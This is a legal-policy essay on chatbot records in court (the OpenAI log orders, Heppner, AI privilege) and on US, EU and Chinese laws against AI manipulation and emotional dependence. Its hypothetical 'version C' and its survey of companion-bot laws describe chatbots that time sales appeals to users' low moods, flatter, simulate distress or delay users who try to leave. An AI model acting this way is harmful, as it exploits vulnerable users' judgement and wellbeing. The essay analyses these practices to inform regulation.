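Most limits on memory and sharing apply to the operator, and they usually don't stop a court from obtaining the records. US state privacy acts generally let companies comply with subpoenas and warrants, and a user's right to deletion does not normally cover records the company must keep by law. An operator that would never sell the depression note in the example may therefore have to hand it over, along with the eighteen months of chats behind it. Police might want the chats as evidence of what the user was planning. The employer in version B might want them if the user sued over the lost promotion. Montana's warrant rule for neurotechnology databases does not cover text.

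### ChatGPT logs in the copyright suits

The broadest rulings so far came from lawsuits to which ChatGPT's users were not parties. The New York Times and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI in federal court in New York, partly because they say ChatGPT can recite their work word for word, and they wanted logs of other people's chats to prove it. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all of ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, so the order preserved conversations that users thought were gone. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June and called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025.

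The parties then fought over which logs the publishers could see. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the publishers asked for 120 million of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI instead offered to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026.

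In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI argued that the publishers had conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 of 20 million conversations, might help their case. Stein replied that the others could matter too, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends on how ChatGPT behaves when it copies nothing. He also found no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method. The publishers had a practical reason to resist OpenAI's offer, since they could not have checked what a search run by OpenAI had missed.

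On privacy, Stein relied on the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that restricts who may see the logs. OpenAI had cited a 2010 case about wiretapped phone calls. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* reports that Stein considered privacy interests in chats weaker because users had "voluntarily disclosed" them to OpenAI, whereas the callers had not known they were being recorded.

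The protective order is probably the most useful of these safeguards, because a court can punish a lawyer who breaks it. Removing names protects users less, because a chat that mentions an unusual job, a small town and a divorce could still identify its writer. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* criticises Wang for apparently believing that anonymisation solves everything.

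The reasoning about voluntary disclosure also does not fit the depression note well, because the user typed the messages but never disclosed that they were depressed. The order covered prompts and outputs, and a note in persistent memory is not clearly either. A party who wanted notes would have to request them separately and explain how users had voluntarily disclosed conclusions they had never seen.

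Demands for logs have grown since. By January 2026 the publishers also wanted deleted chats (Belanger, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, 2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). A short storage period reduces what exists when a suit begins, but a judge can still suspend deletion afterwards. A drafter who wants deletion rules to remain effective should specify when a court may suspend deletion, for whose records and for how long.

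### *United States v. Heppner*

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the same New York court considered whether a defendant's chats with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, were privileged. He believed that no American court had yet ruled on this. Prosecutors had accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on what the government might charge and how he might respond, though his lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents searched his home when they arrested him in November 2025 and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had given Claude information he had learned from them, had written the reports in order to talk to them, and had later shared the contents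 with them.

Rakoff rejected both protections they claimed. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought that alone defeated the claim. He also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He found the purpose of the chats a closer question. If the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as an accountant can when a lawyer needs one to understand a client's affairs. But Heppner had acted on his own, and sending the results to his lawyers later could not make them privileged.

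The work product doctrine protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a case. It did not protect Heppner's reports, for similar reasons. His lawyers had not requested the reports and conceded that the reports did not reflect their strategy when he wrote them. Rakoff declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier decision from the same court that had protected a litigant's material without proof that a lawyer had directed the work.

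The FBI found the documents in Heppner's home under a warrant that his lawyers did not challenge, so Rakoff did not have to decide what police must show to get chats from Anthropic. People without lawyers may fare better than Heppner did. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, defend the *Heppner* ruling but treat self-represented litigants as a separate issue. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also from February 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the AI material of a plaintiff without a lawyer, reasoning that typing something into a chatbot does not disclose it to the other side. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the *Heppner* reasoning extends to some enterprise services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions.

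Rakoff's reasoning on confidentiality is the part of the opinion most likely to affect ordinary users. He cited Stein's order for the view that AI users lack substantial privacy interests in chats they have voluntarily disclosed. This goes further than the copyright rulings, in which Stein considered those interests weaker than the ones in secret wiretaps and Wang accepted that they were "sincere". If other judges adopt Rakoff's version, a clause in a privacy policy could decide how much protection a user has in court. A legislature can prevent this by providing that storing a chat with an operator, or accepting the operator's terms, does not by itself end the user's expectation of confidentiality.

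### Proposals for an AI privilege

A privilege lets someone keep a communication out of court even if it is relevant. In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, Altman called for something like an "AI privilege" and wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. That September he said OpenAI was urging policymakers to adopt such protection, with exceptions for dangers such as threats to life.

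The closest precedent for a privilege covering conversations with AI companions is the psychotherapist privilege, which the US Supreme Court recognised in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) because patients who fear exposure will not speak frankly. This argument is weaker for assistants, because people already confide in them without a privilege, as Zaman and Garimella found. But many users may not know that a court can order the disclosure of their logs, and they might grow more guarded as cases like Heppner's become familiar.

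Ira Robbins, a law professor whose essay *Against an AI Privilege* Rakoff quotes, objects that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship". A lawyer is licensed, owes duties to the client and can face discipline, none of which is true of an assistant. Supporters of an AI privilege could reply that a statute can impose such duties on the operator. But the operator would then have to behave like a confidant, which would be hard to claim if it mined chats for advertising or training.

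Courts also lose evidence when they recognise a privilege, so Rakoff, following precedent, read the existing ones narrowly. A person who asks an assistant how to hide money from investors should not be able to keep the answer out of evidence. The usual exception for communications that further a crime would cover this request, but not a later confession to the assistant.

A privilege could also protect the company that proposes it. In the copyright suits, OpenAI was the party in a position to assert the privacy interests of millions of absent users, whose logs were also evidence against the company. Families suing over harms from chatbots also need transcripts to show what the software told their relatives. A company that could invoke its users' privilege in these cases could conceal its own conduct.

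This is largely a drafting problem. A statute could give the privilege to the user alone, allow the user's family or estate to waive it after a death, and bar operators from relying on it in lawsuits over their own products. Legislators would still have to decide which chats qualify, since a privilege for everything typed to any assistant would cover spreadsheets and shopping lists.

A warrant requirement would protect most users with less loss of evidence. Police could still read chats, but only after a judge found good reason to believe that they contain evidence of a crime. The US Supreme Court took this approach to phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), even though the phone company held them, because people cannot easily live without a phone. Bloomberg Law's *Client's AI Chats Aren't Privileged. What's the Rule for Counsel?* raises the possibility that courts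 will expand privacy for AI as they did for phones. Without waiting for the courts, a drafter could have the statute require a warrant for both chats and derived notes, limit the warrant to a stated period and subject, and make the police notify the user once doing so would no longer harm the investigation. A privilege could then cover assistants that people use under a lawyer's or therapist's direction, as Rakoff's remarks suggest.

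### Typed thoughts and the absolute protection of thought

Freedom of thought seems to offer stronger protection than a privilege or a warrant requirement, because no state may limit its inner part for any reason. Whether it helps a user depends on when a thought stops being inner.

On the narrow reading, a thought becomes expression or correspondence once a person puts it into words outside their head, so a state may restrict or inspect a typed message under proper safeguards. UN Human Rights Council resolution 58/6 fits this reading because it identifies the danger of neurotechnology as the manipulation of "thoughts inside the brain", although the Council was not considering chatbots. Court practice is a closer fit, since the March 2026 order in the copyright suits also made OpenAI hand over parts of its president's journal. If a judge can order the release of a private journal in a commercial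 dispute, there seems little reason to exempt a chat log in a murder inquiry.

The broad reading rests on the idea that people often think by writing. Someone who types "do I even want this job?" to an assistant at midnight is working out what they believe and does not mean anyone else to read it. Some contributors to Shaheed's report would count diaries as thought on similar grounds. Supporters also see the UN's latest work as widening the concept. ИноСМИ's *Антиутопия близко* (2026), a Russian translation of a New York Times article, quotes Ienca as saying that the issue now goes beyond the classic forms of self-expression and freedom of thought, though he was discussing brain devices. The weakness of the broad reading is that people also use assistants to carry out instructions. A request to draft a threatening letter is not private reflection, and a court would need to read both kinds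 of message to separate them.

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they sometimes imagine hitting their manager. Under both the narrow and the broad reading, the state may not punish the user for imagining it. If somebody later attacks the manager, the narrow reading allows police with a warrant to use the message as evidence of motive, but the broad reading does not.

The narrow reading is more likely to prevail in court, but it leaves room for an argument about the depression note. If typing a thought makes it expression, a thought that the user never typed is still inner. Anyone who uses software to work out a person's unstated thoughts from their messages is trying to obtain what nobody may force that person to reveal. A court could therefore let investigators read the words but forbid them to compel such an analysis. No court seems to have taken this approach, so a legislature that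 favours it should write it into the statute.

### The UN report on neurotechnology in justice systems

UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the equivalent problem for brain data in *Human rights in the administration of justice* (A/81/351), a report dated 27 August 2026. A senior UN human rights official presented it to the General Assembly in October. According to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), it makes ten non-binding recommendations to states. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), the report warns that governments could obtain data from gaming or wellness headsets, or that the data could become evidence in court. The same can happen to a chat log, which people also create for their own purposes.

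Not all of the limits suit chats equally well.

| Recommended limit for neurotechnology | Would it suit chat records? |
|---|---|
| No compulsory use, including to detect lies, predict behaviour or decode thoughts | Yes for forced sessions with a chatbot and for software that claims to decode intentions from chats; not for reading existing messages |
| Explicit, revocable consent, with access to an independent lawyer | Only for new questioning; a suspect could otherwise block every search |
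| Independent scientific validation before use as evidence | Yes for conclusions drawn by software; a transcript only needs proof that it is genuine and complete |
| No evidence obtained by torture or in breach of freedom of thought | Yes, but its reach depends on what counts as thought |
| Highest protection for neural data, with limits on sale, retention and sharing | Partly; a warrant rule is a workable equivalent |

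The ban on compulsion is the hardest rule to transfer from brain recordings to chat logs because most chats already exist when an investigation starts. Police who put a brain-recording headset on a suspect force the suspect to produce new evidence. Protections against self-incrimination generally cover what the authorities make a person say, not what the person wrote freely beforehand.

Of the rules for brain data, the validation requirement transfers best to assistant records. Guterres warns against treating brain signals as "direct indicators of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness", and a prosecutor could make the same mistake with a label in an assistant's memory. The depression classifier that Sehgal and colleagues tested is nowhere near accurate enough to establish someone's state of mind on the night of a crime.

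Experience in India suggests that police may keep using a weak test even when courts don't accept its results. Police there have used a test called BEOS since the 2000s, in which a suspect wears a headset and listens to statements about a crime while software looks for signs that they lived through the events. ИноСМИ reports that a government committee criticised the method in 2008 and that no Indian court formally accepts the results, yet investigators have used it in hundreds of cases. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that forcing people to undergo a related brain test, a polygraph or narcoanalysis breaches the protection against self-incrimination. Tests with consent remain legal, and some suspects request BEOS to try to clear their names. Police could likewise use software to search seized chats for the "most hostile" suspect and never show a court the score, so a rule should restrict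 that use as well as the admission of the result in court.

### California's AB 1883 and the employer in version B

An employer does not need a court order to access assistant records if the assistant already runs on its systems. California's AB 1883, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 as Chapter 853, restricts what such an employer may do from 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the chaptered text, which bars employers, including public bodies, from using a workplace surveillance tool that uses AI to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data.

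The act that passed is much shorter than earlier versions. The California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), which analyzes the May text, describes further bans on inferring whether workers were engaging in legally protected activity and on drawing conclusions from how they walk. Senate amendments also removed employees' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Summaries of the older text still circulate, so anyone citing the act should check the chaptered version.

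In version B, the ban on collecting neural data does not help the employee, because the act uses the definition of neural data in California's privacy law, which excludes conclusions drawn from text. The ban on inferring emotions is more useful because it applies whatever the source of the data, and the definition of a surveillance tool includes systems that collect employees' communications. It therefore covers text, unlike the AI Act's ban as the European Commission reads it. The act also makes no exception for consent, so being open about the note does not help the employer.

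The employer would still have two arguments. It could claim that depression is a health condition and not an "emotional state", which the act leaves undefined. A court might well reject this if the software based its conclusion on signs of low mood, but "emotional or mental state, including a mental health condition" would have removed the doubt. If the employee subscribed to the assistant privately and the operator sent over a finished conclusion, the employer might also avoid liability by arguing that it had only read the result and had never used the tool on anyone. A drafter should therefore forbid employers to obtain or rely on such inferences as well as to make them. Even if one of these arguments succeeded, an employer who denies a promotion over depression, real or perceived, risks breaching California's disability discrimination law.

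The safety clause is also ambiguous. It allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if" they fall outside the bans. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* takes this to mean that safety tools must also avoid the forbidden inferences. An employer could instead read it as a separate exception and claim that its depression notes help prevent accidents. The firm's reading makes better sense, since the other would let almost any employer escape the bans by mentioning safety.

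The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, with penalties of up to $500 for each violation. An employer that scored 1,000 workers and updated the scores weekly for a year would face up to $500,000 if each worker counted as one violation, but up to $26 million if each weekly update counted separately.

AB 1883 does not stop a manager from personally reading an employee's chats, or from using software to predict who will resign, because resigning is not an emotion. European human rights law does address the reading of messages. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an employee's messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the employee because its courts had not properly checked whether he was told about the monitoring in advance or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A rule for workplace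 assistants could adopt both tests and require employers to keep health questions and other personal chats out of the logs managers can open.

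## Rules against manipulation and emotional dependence

In version C of the example, the operator shares the depression note with no one but secretly times its subscription appeals to the user's low moods. Limits on disclosure do little for this user, and only a rule about influence can stop the timed appeals. Such a rule is hard to write because most influence is harmless and much of it is welcome. Someone who asks an assistant whether to take a job wants the answer to affect the decision.

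### Telling advice, persuasion and manipulation apart

Advice helps a person towards something they already want. Persuasion openly tries to change what they want or believe by giving them reasons. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, for instance by hiding what is going on or by choosing a moment when they are unlikely to think clearly.

The same sentence can be advice, persuasion or manipulation, depending on the context. For example, an assistant might write, "The paid plan remembers more of your conversations and costs $20 a month." This is advice if the user asked what the plan offers, and persuasion if it appears in a labelled advertisement. It is manipulation if software sends it at one in the morning because it estimates that the user feels too low to think it over. A filter that checks only the assistant's words cannot distinguish these cases, so a rule has to be based on why the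 message was sent at that moment.

California's SB 1119, the 2026 act on children's chatbots, defines a "dark pattern" as a design choice with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", in the text that CalMatters reproduces. This definition depends on effects, so nobody has to prove what the operator intended. In version C, the operator's sales figures could be evidence. If 2% of users accept the offer at random times and 6% accept it on bad evenings, offering it on bad evenings sells 40 extra subscriptions for every 1,000 offers.

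Extra sales do not prove manipulation. A shop that moves its umbrellas to the door when it rains also sells more of them, but rain makes an umbrella more useful, whereas a low mood mainly makes the buyer less careful. The operator of a companion app would reply that its product is most useful on a lonely evening, and sometimes it would be right. A court would have to decide whether the extra sales came from a more useful product or a less careful buyer. This question does not arise under SB 1119, whose definition applies only to the screens where families find the safety features and controls. It would not cover version C even if the user were a child.

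A definition based on exploiting a vulnerability fits version C better, and it still applies if the operator discloses the timing. However, with the 80% classifier described earlier, most of the people who received the appeals would not be depressed, and the operator could argue that it had not exploited any vulnerability in their case. A drafter can prevent this by having the definition cover appeals aimed at a vulnerability that the software attributes to someone, whether or not they have it.

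Another test is whether the influence is hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Version C meets this definition, but an operator could try to fall outside it by disclosing the influence in a sentence in the settings menu.

California legislators also tried to define flattery. An April 2026 Assembly analysis of AB 2023, the bill that ran alongside SB 1119, described "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement, and "excessively sycophantic" as doing so to an extent likely to subvert or impair the user's autonomy. The enacted SB 1119 uses neither term and instead requires reasonable measures against praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". The dropped definition was better in one respect,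 since it tied flattery to the operator's commercial gain.

| Definition | Does version C meet it? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Impairs autonomy, decision-making or choice | Probably | Evidence that the offer really is more useful at that moment |
| Exploits a vulnerability | Yes, if a low mood counts | A closed list of vulnerabilities that leaves out moods |
| Hidden influence on decisions | Yes | Telling users about the timing |
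| Excessively sycophantic | No | Flattery in the sales message |

A drafter can avoid much of this uncertainty by naming the prohibited practice. A clause could forbid operators from using inferences about a user's emotional or mental state, whether or not they are correct, to choose the timing, wording or price of a commercial appeal. It would also have to cover software that learns the timing by itself. Crisis referrals would be unaffected because they sell nothing. Such a clause would not cover practices invented later, so a general definition is still useful as a backstop.

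### The European Union's bans and the harm threshold

The EU's AI Act contains two general bans on manipulation, which have applied since February 2025. They cover AI systems of every kind and protect adults as well as children, so a general assistant has no exemption. Article 5(1)(a) applies when all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
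2. Its objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Version C plausibly meets the first three conditions. The word "purposefully" does not necessarily rule it out, because the European Commission accepts in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it.

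The fourth condition, that the harm be significant, is the difficult one. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only physical and psychological harm, but the final text also covers financial harm. A $20 subscription that the user regrets a week later would hardly qualify. Someone on benefits who spends thousands on gifts for a companion would have a much stronger case, as would someone whose depression deepened because of the appeals. Harm can build up over time, but nobody knows yet how courts will add up many small losses.

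Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Unlike the ban on hidden or deceptive techniques, it doesn't require any such technique, but it has the same harm threshold and covers only a short list of vulnerabilities. Long-term depression could count as a disability, but a bad week would not. The Commission's guidelines also leave out loneliness, the most obvious weakness for an AI companion to exploit, because anyone may experience it. Exploiting loneliness can still fall under the ban on hidden or deceptive techniques.

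Ordinary EU consumer law may suit version C better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lets authorities treat a practice as aggressive if a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The practice need only be likely to lead to a purchase the consumer would not otherwise have made, and the loss need not be large. The operator could still argue that it did not know the user was depressed, because it had only guessed.

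The Commission wants to fill some of these gaps with a Digital Fairness Act. Its 2024 review of consumer law criticised dark patterns, addictive design and personalised selling that exploits people's weaknesses. The Commission held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, and companies normally get time to adapt, so the act is unlikely to bind any operator for several years. For now, the plan mainly shows which practices the Commission thinks existing law handles badly.

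### Four approaches in American companion laws

American legislators have mostly regulated products that behave like companions, without defining manipulation in general. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with such laws by September. All twelve require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but their other requirements vary.

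**Disclosure.** New York's 2025 law relies mainly on disclosure. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes products "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so it probably doesn't cover the mail assistant in the example. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the operator must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human. This opening notice is required at most once a day, but the operator must repeat the notice at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

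The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human, but its definition covers any system that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship, and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs." The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* notes that such a definition can cover tutoring systems and general-purpose chatbots even if companionship is not their main function.

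Many users do not need to be told that an AI companion is software. Someone who pays for one already knows this, and a reminder after three hours does not protect them against version C. A notice that the operator times its offers to the user's mood would be more useful, but none of these laws requires one.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, comes closest to a list of manipulative techniques. When an operator knows a user is a minor, or its product is directed at minors, it must take reasonable measures against techniques that cause the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship. The list includes prompting the user to return for companionship, excessive praise meant to build attachment, romantic role-play, promoting isolation from family or friends, and asking for purchases "framed as necessary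 to maintain the relationship". Version C adapted for a child could escape the last item, because an offer can arrive at the worst possible moment without mentioning the relationship.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a narrower definition, similar to New York's 2025 definition. For minors, it requires reasonable measures against reward systems designed to maximise the time they spend with the chatbot, and against statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user". Read literally, the quoted phrase covers a chatbot that pretends to depend on the child, but not the child's dependence on the chatbot.

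Washington forbids chatbots from simulating distress or abandonment when a minor wants to leave, and Oregon has a similar rule. These rules target guilt, but in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, appealing to curiosity by hinting that there was one more thing to say kept people about twice as long as a guilt appeal did. Oregon's provision does not mention curiosity. Washington's rule against statements designed to discourage breaks might cover such hints, as might a similar rule in California's SB 1119. A drafter should forbid any attempt to delay a user who has said goodbye, whatever emotion it appeals to.

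The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) reaches further. It covers publicly available systems that primarily simulate human conversation and requires operators to estimate users' ages. According to Tobey and colleagues, operators must also take reasonable measures to keep the service's replies to minors from simulating emotional dependence or cutting them off from people who could support them. In August, the state's attorney general proposed rules on what counts as reasonable, including whether safeguards were available and effective and how well the operator tested, monitored and corrected its system. No other state has comparable guidance, so these rules could influence how courts elsewhere interpret similar wording.

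SB 1119 replaces SB 243's provisions for known minors from July 2027. It includes measures against flattery, romance and claims of a special understanding of the child, and it sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. These limits address dependence more directly than any rule about the chatbot's wording, but they are crude. Time spent getting help with an essay counts the same as time spent talking to a simulated friend, and a teenager who reaches the limit can switch to another operator's chatbot because the daily total covers only one operator's products.

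Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), operators may not let minors use an AI companion if they could reasonably foresee that it can engage in certain harmful interactions. PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* reports that these include encouraging self-harm, violence and disordered eating. The definition of a companion covers any model that communicates in natural language and simulates human conversation, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. An operator's efforts to prevent harm therefore help only if they make the harmful behaviour unforeseeable.

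**Banned features.** The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars chatbot features for minors, including outputs that suggest the chatbot is alive or feels emotions, imply a personal or professional relationship, present personal opinions or emotional appeals, or engage in "flattery or sycophancy". It also bars unsolicited questions about the user's emotions. The act makes no exception for operators that took reasonable measures, and the attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship.

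| Law | What it asks for | What an adult gets | Does it reach a general assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 2025 | Disclosure and crisis protocol | The same as a minor | Probably not |
| California SB 243 | Disclosure and crisis protocol | Notice if misled; crisis protocol | Often |
| Washington HB 2225 | Reasonable measures for minors | Regular notice; no claims to be human; crisis protocol | Often |
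| Oregon SB 1546 | Reasonable measures for minors | Notice if misled; crisis protocol | Only if it behaves like a companion |
| Colorado HB26-1263 | Reasonable measures for minors | Notice; crisis protocol; no claims to match licensed professionals | Probably |
| Connecticut SB 5 | No foreseeably harmful chatbot for minors | Notice and crisis protocol | Yes |
| New York S9051B | No banned features | All protections, until an age check shows they are an adult | Yes |

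In all seven, the rules on emotional dependence apply to minors or, in New York's newer act, to people who have not proved that they are adults. In version C, adults get a reminder that the assistant is not human. Under the newer New York act, adults who pass the age check lose a protection against flattery that some of them might want to keep. Workers get less protection still, because SB 1119 and S9051B exempt tools that businesses provide to their own staff.

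Other cases fall to general consumer law, which applies whether or not a product is a companion. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. A state could also argue that secretly timing sales to a user's low moods is unfair, but no court has ruled on that question.

### China's rules on human-like services

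China regulates emotional dependence in adults as well. In April 2026 its internet regulator and four other agencies issued interim measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services. The measures took effect on 15 July and cover services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service and work assistants that do not offer such interaction. Providers may not manipulate users' emotions to lead them into unreasonable decisions, or encourage dependence that damages their real relationships. They must send a reminder to people who have used the service for two hours without a break, and must let users leave when they ask to. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

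Version C would breach the rule on unreasonable decisions if the assistant counted as an emotional service, but an operator could argue that mail and calendar software is not one. The measures are a poor model in some respects, because they are part of a system of state control over what chatbots may say about politics. A strong rule on dependence can also require the inferences that mental privacy rules restrict, which is a problem any government would face. An operator cannot step in when an adult becomes too attached unless it watches for attachment, and the December 2025 draft required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they had become. Time limits and a ban on delaying users who try to leave avoid this problem, because neither requires the operator to know how the user feels.

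### Vague terms and single stray outputs

Critics say operators cannot tell what these laws forbid. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Washington's act leaves "excessive praise" and "trusted adult" undefined, and that its rule against encouraging secrecy may be hard to apply when a child lives with conflict or abuse. SB 1119 handles that case better because it expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and unsafe circumstances. Justine Gluck, also of the Forum, told LaCasse that under New York's newer act it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a child asks which of two essays is better, the chatbot has to give a judgement without framing it as a personal opinion.

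Some vagueness is tolerable, because courts regularly apply words such as "unfair" and "reasonable", and a precise list is easy to evade, as the curiosity tactic shows. Vagueness is worse when combined with strict liability for each reply. Language models generate text partly at random, so an operator cannot guarantee that a model will never produce a certain kind of sentence. If a model improperly flatters a child in one reply out of 100,000, and children in a state receive two million replies a day, that makes 20 violations a day.

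The laws treat these 20 replies differently. In Washington and Oregon, the test would be whether the operator's safeguards were reasonable. In Connecticut, the replies would be evidence that the chatbot is capable of the conduct, if that conduct were on the list. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that the Connecticut law may work as a ban on providing chatbots to anyone under 18. New York's text is less clear, because it prohibits "design features" that generate the banned outputs, and one stray sentence is not obviously a feature. But the definition also applies "at any point" during an interaction, which favours the stricter reading.

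A drafter could reduce the problem by regulating failure rates. The operator would test the chatbot with a standard set of conversations, publish how often it delayed a user's goodbye or praised a plainly bad decision, and stay below a ceiling set by the regulator. The operator would have a separate duty to correct any failure it learned about. The ceiling would be somewhat arbitrary, and operators might train their models on the test, so the regulator would have to change the conversations regularly. Even a low rate could be too high for conduct such as encouraging suicide, where a stricter standard is easier to justify than for flattery.

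The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the New York bill would cover homework tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants. The enacted exemptions help such tools little, because few products built on a general language model can guarantee that they will stay on one topic. The law's breadth is partly deliberate, and it is defensible because children confide in general assistants too. The council's objection is stronger for coding tools. A rule against particular conduct, such as simulating a relationship, would burden a coding assistant very little, but New York's ban on using older personal information could affect any product with memory.

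### Free speech and the *Garcia* ruling

In the United States, operators can also argue that these laws violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, let most of the claims proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

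The ruling is narrower than some accounts suggest. Conway did not decide that chatbot output is never speech, and she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the decision. The case also concerned a claim for damages after a death, whereas a statute that bans flattery or opinions in advance regulates content much more directly.

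Older Supreme Court cases point in different directions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors and rejected the argument that interactive media deserve less protection. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages, but that case concerned material that states may already keep from minors. That category has never included flattery or personal opinions, so New York's ban on opinions looks like the provision in these laws most vulnerable to a legal challenge. Brief factual notices that the user is talking to an AI are much safer.

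A ban on selling timed to a user's mood would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a ban on opinions, because courts allow more regulation of commercial speech. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) would still be an obstacle. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug marketers from using records of what doctors prescribed, partly because Vermont left almost everyone else free to use the same records. A safer statute would restrict the operator's use of mental-state inferences generally, with marketing as one example, and explain why a hidden appeal to a low mood impairs the buyer's choice.

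### The burden of age checks

Rules that protect only minors depend on identifying them, and states differ on when an operator's duties begin. Washington's duties begin when the operator knows that a user is a minor or directs the product at minors. The Reason Foundation objected in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) that the bill pushed operators towards age verification but was vague about the steps they should take. Oregon also covers an operator with "reason to believe" that a user is a minor, which may require it to act on hints in the conversation.

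New York is the strictest. An operator may take a user's word for being a minor but not for being an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information afterwards unless the law requires otherwise. These safeguards answer part of the privacy objection, but people who tell an assistant things they would tell nobody else may reasonably dislike any age check.

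Estimating age from the conversation avoids asking for documents but adds another inference about the user. It may also be unreliable. The model in Zaman and Garimella's study was poor at guessing age, although the study did not test a commercial age checker. A middle-aged user who writes like a teenager could lose features, and a 15-year-old who writes like an adult could get them.

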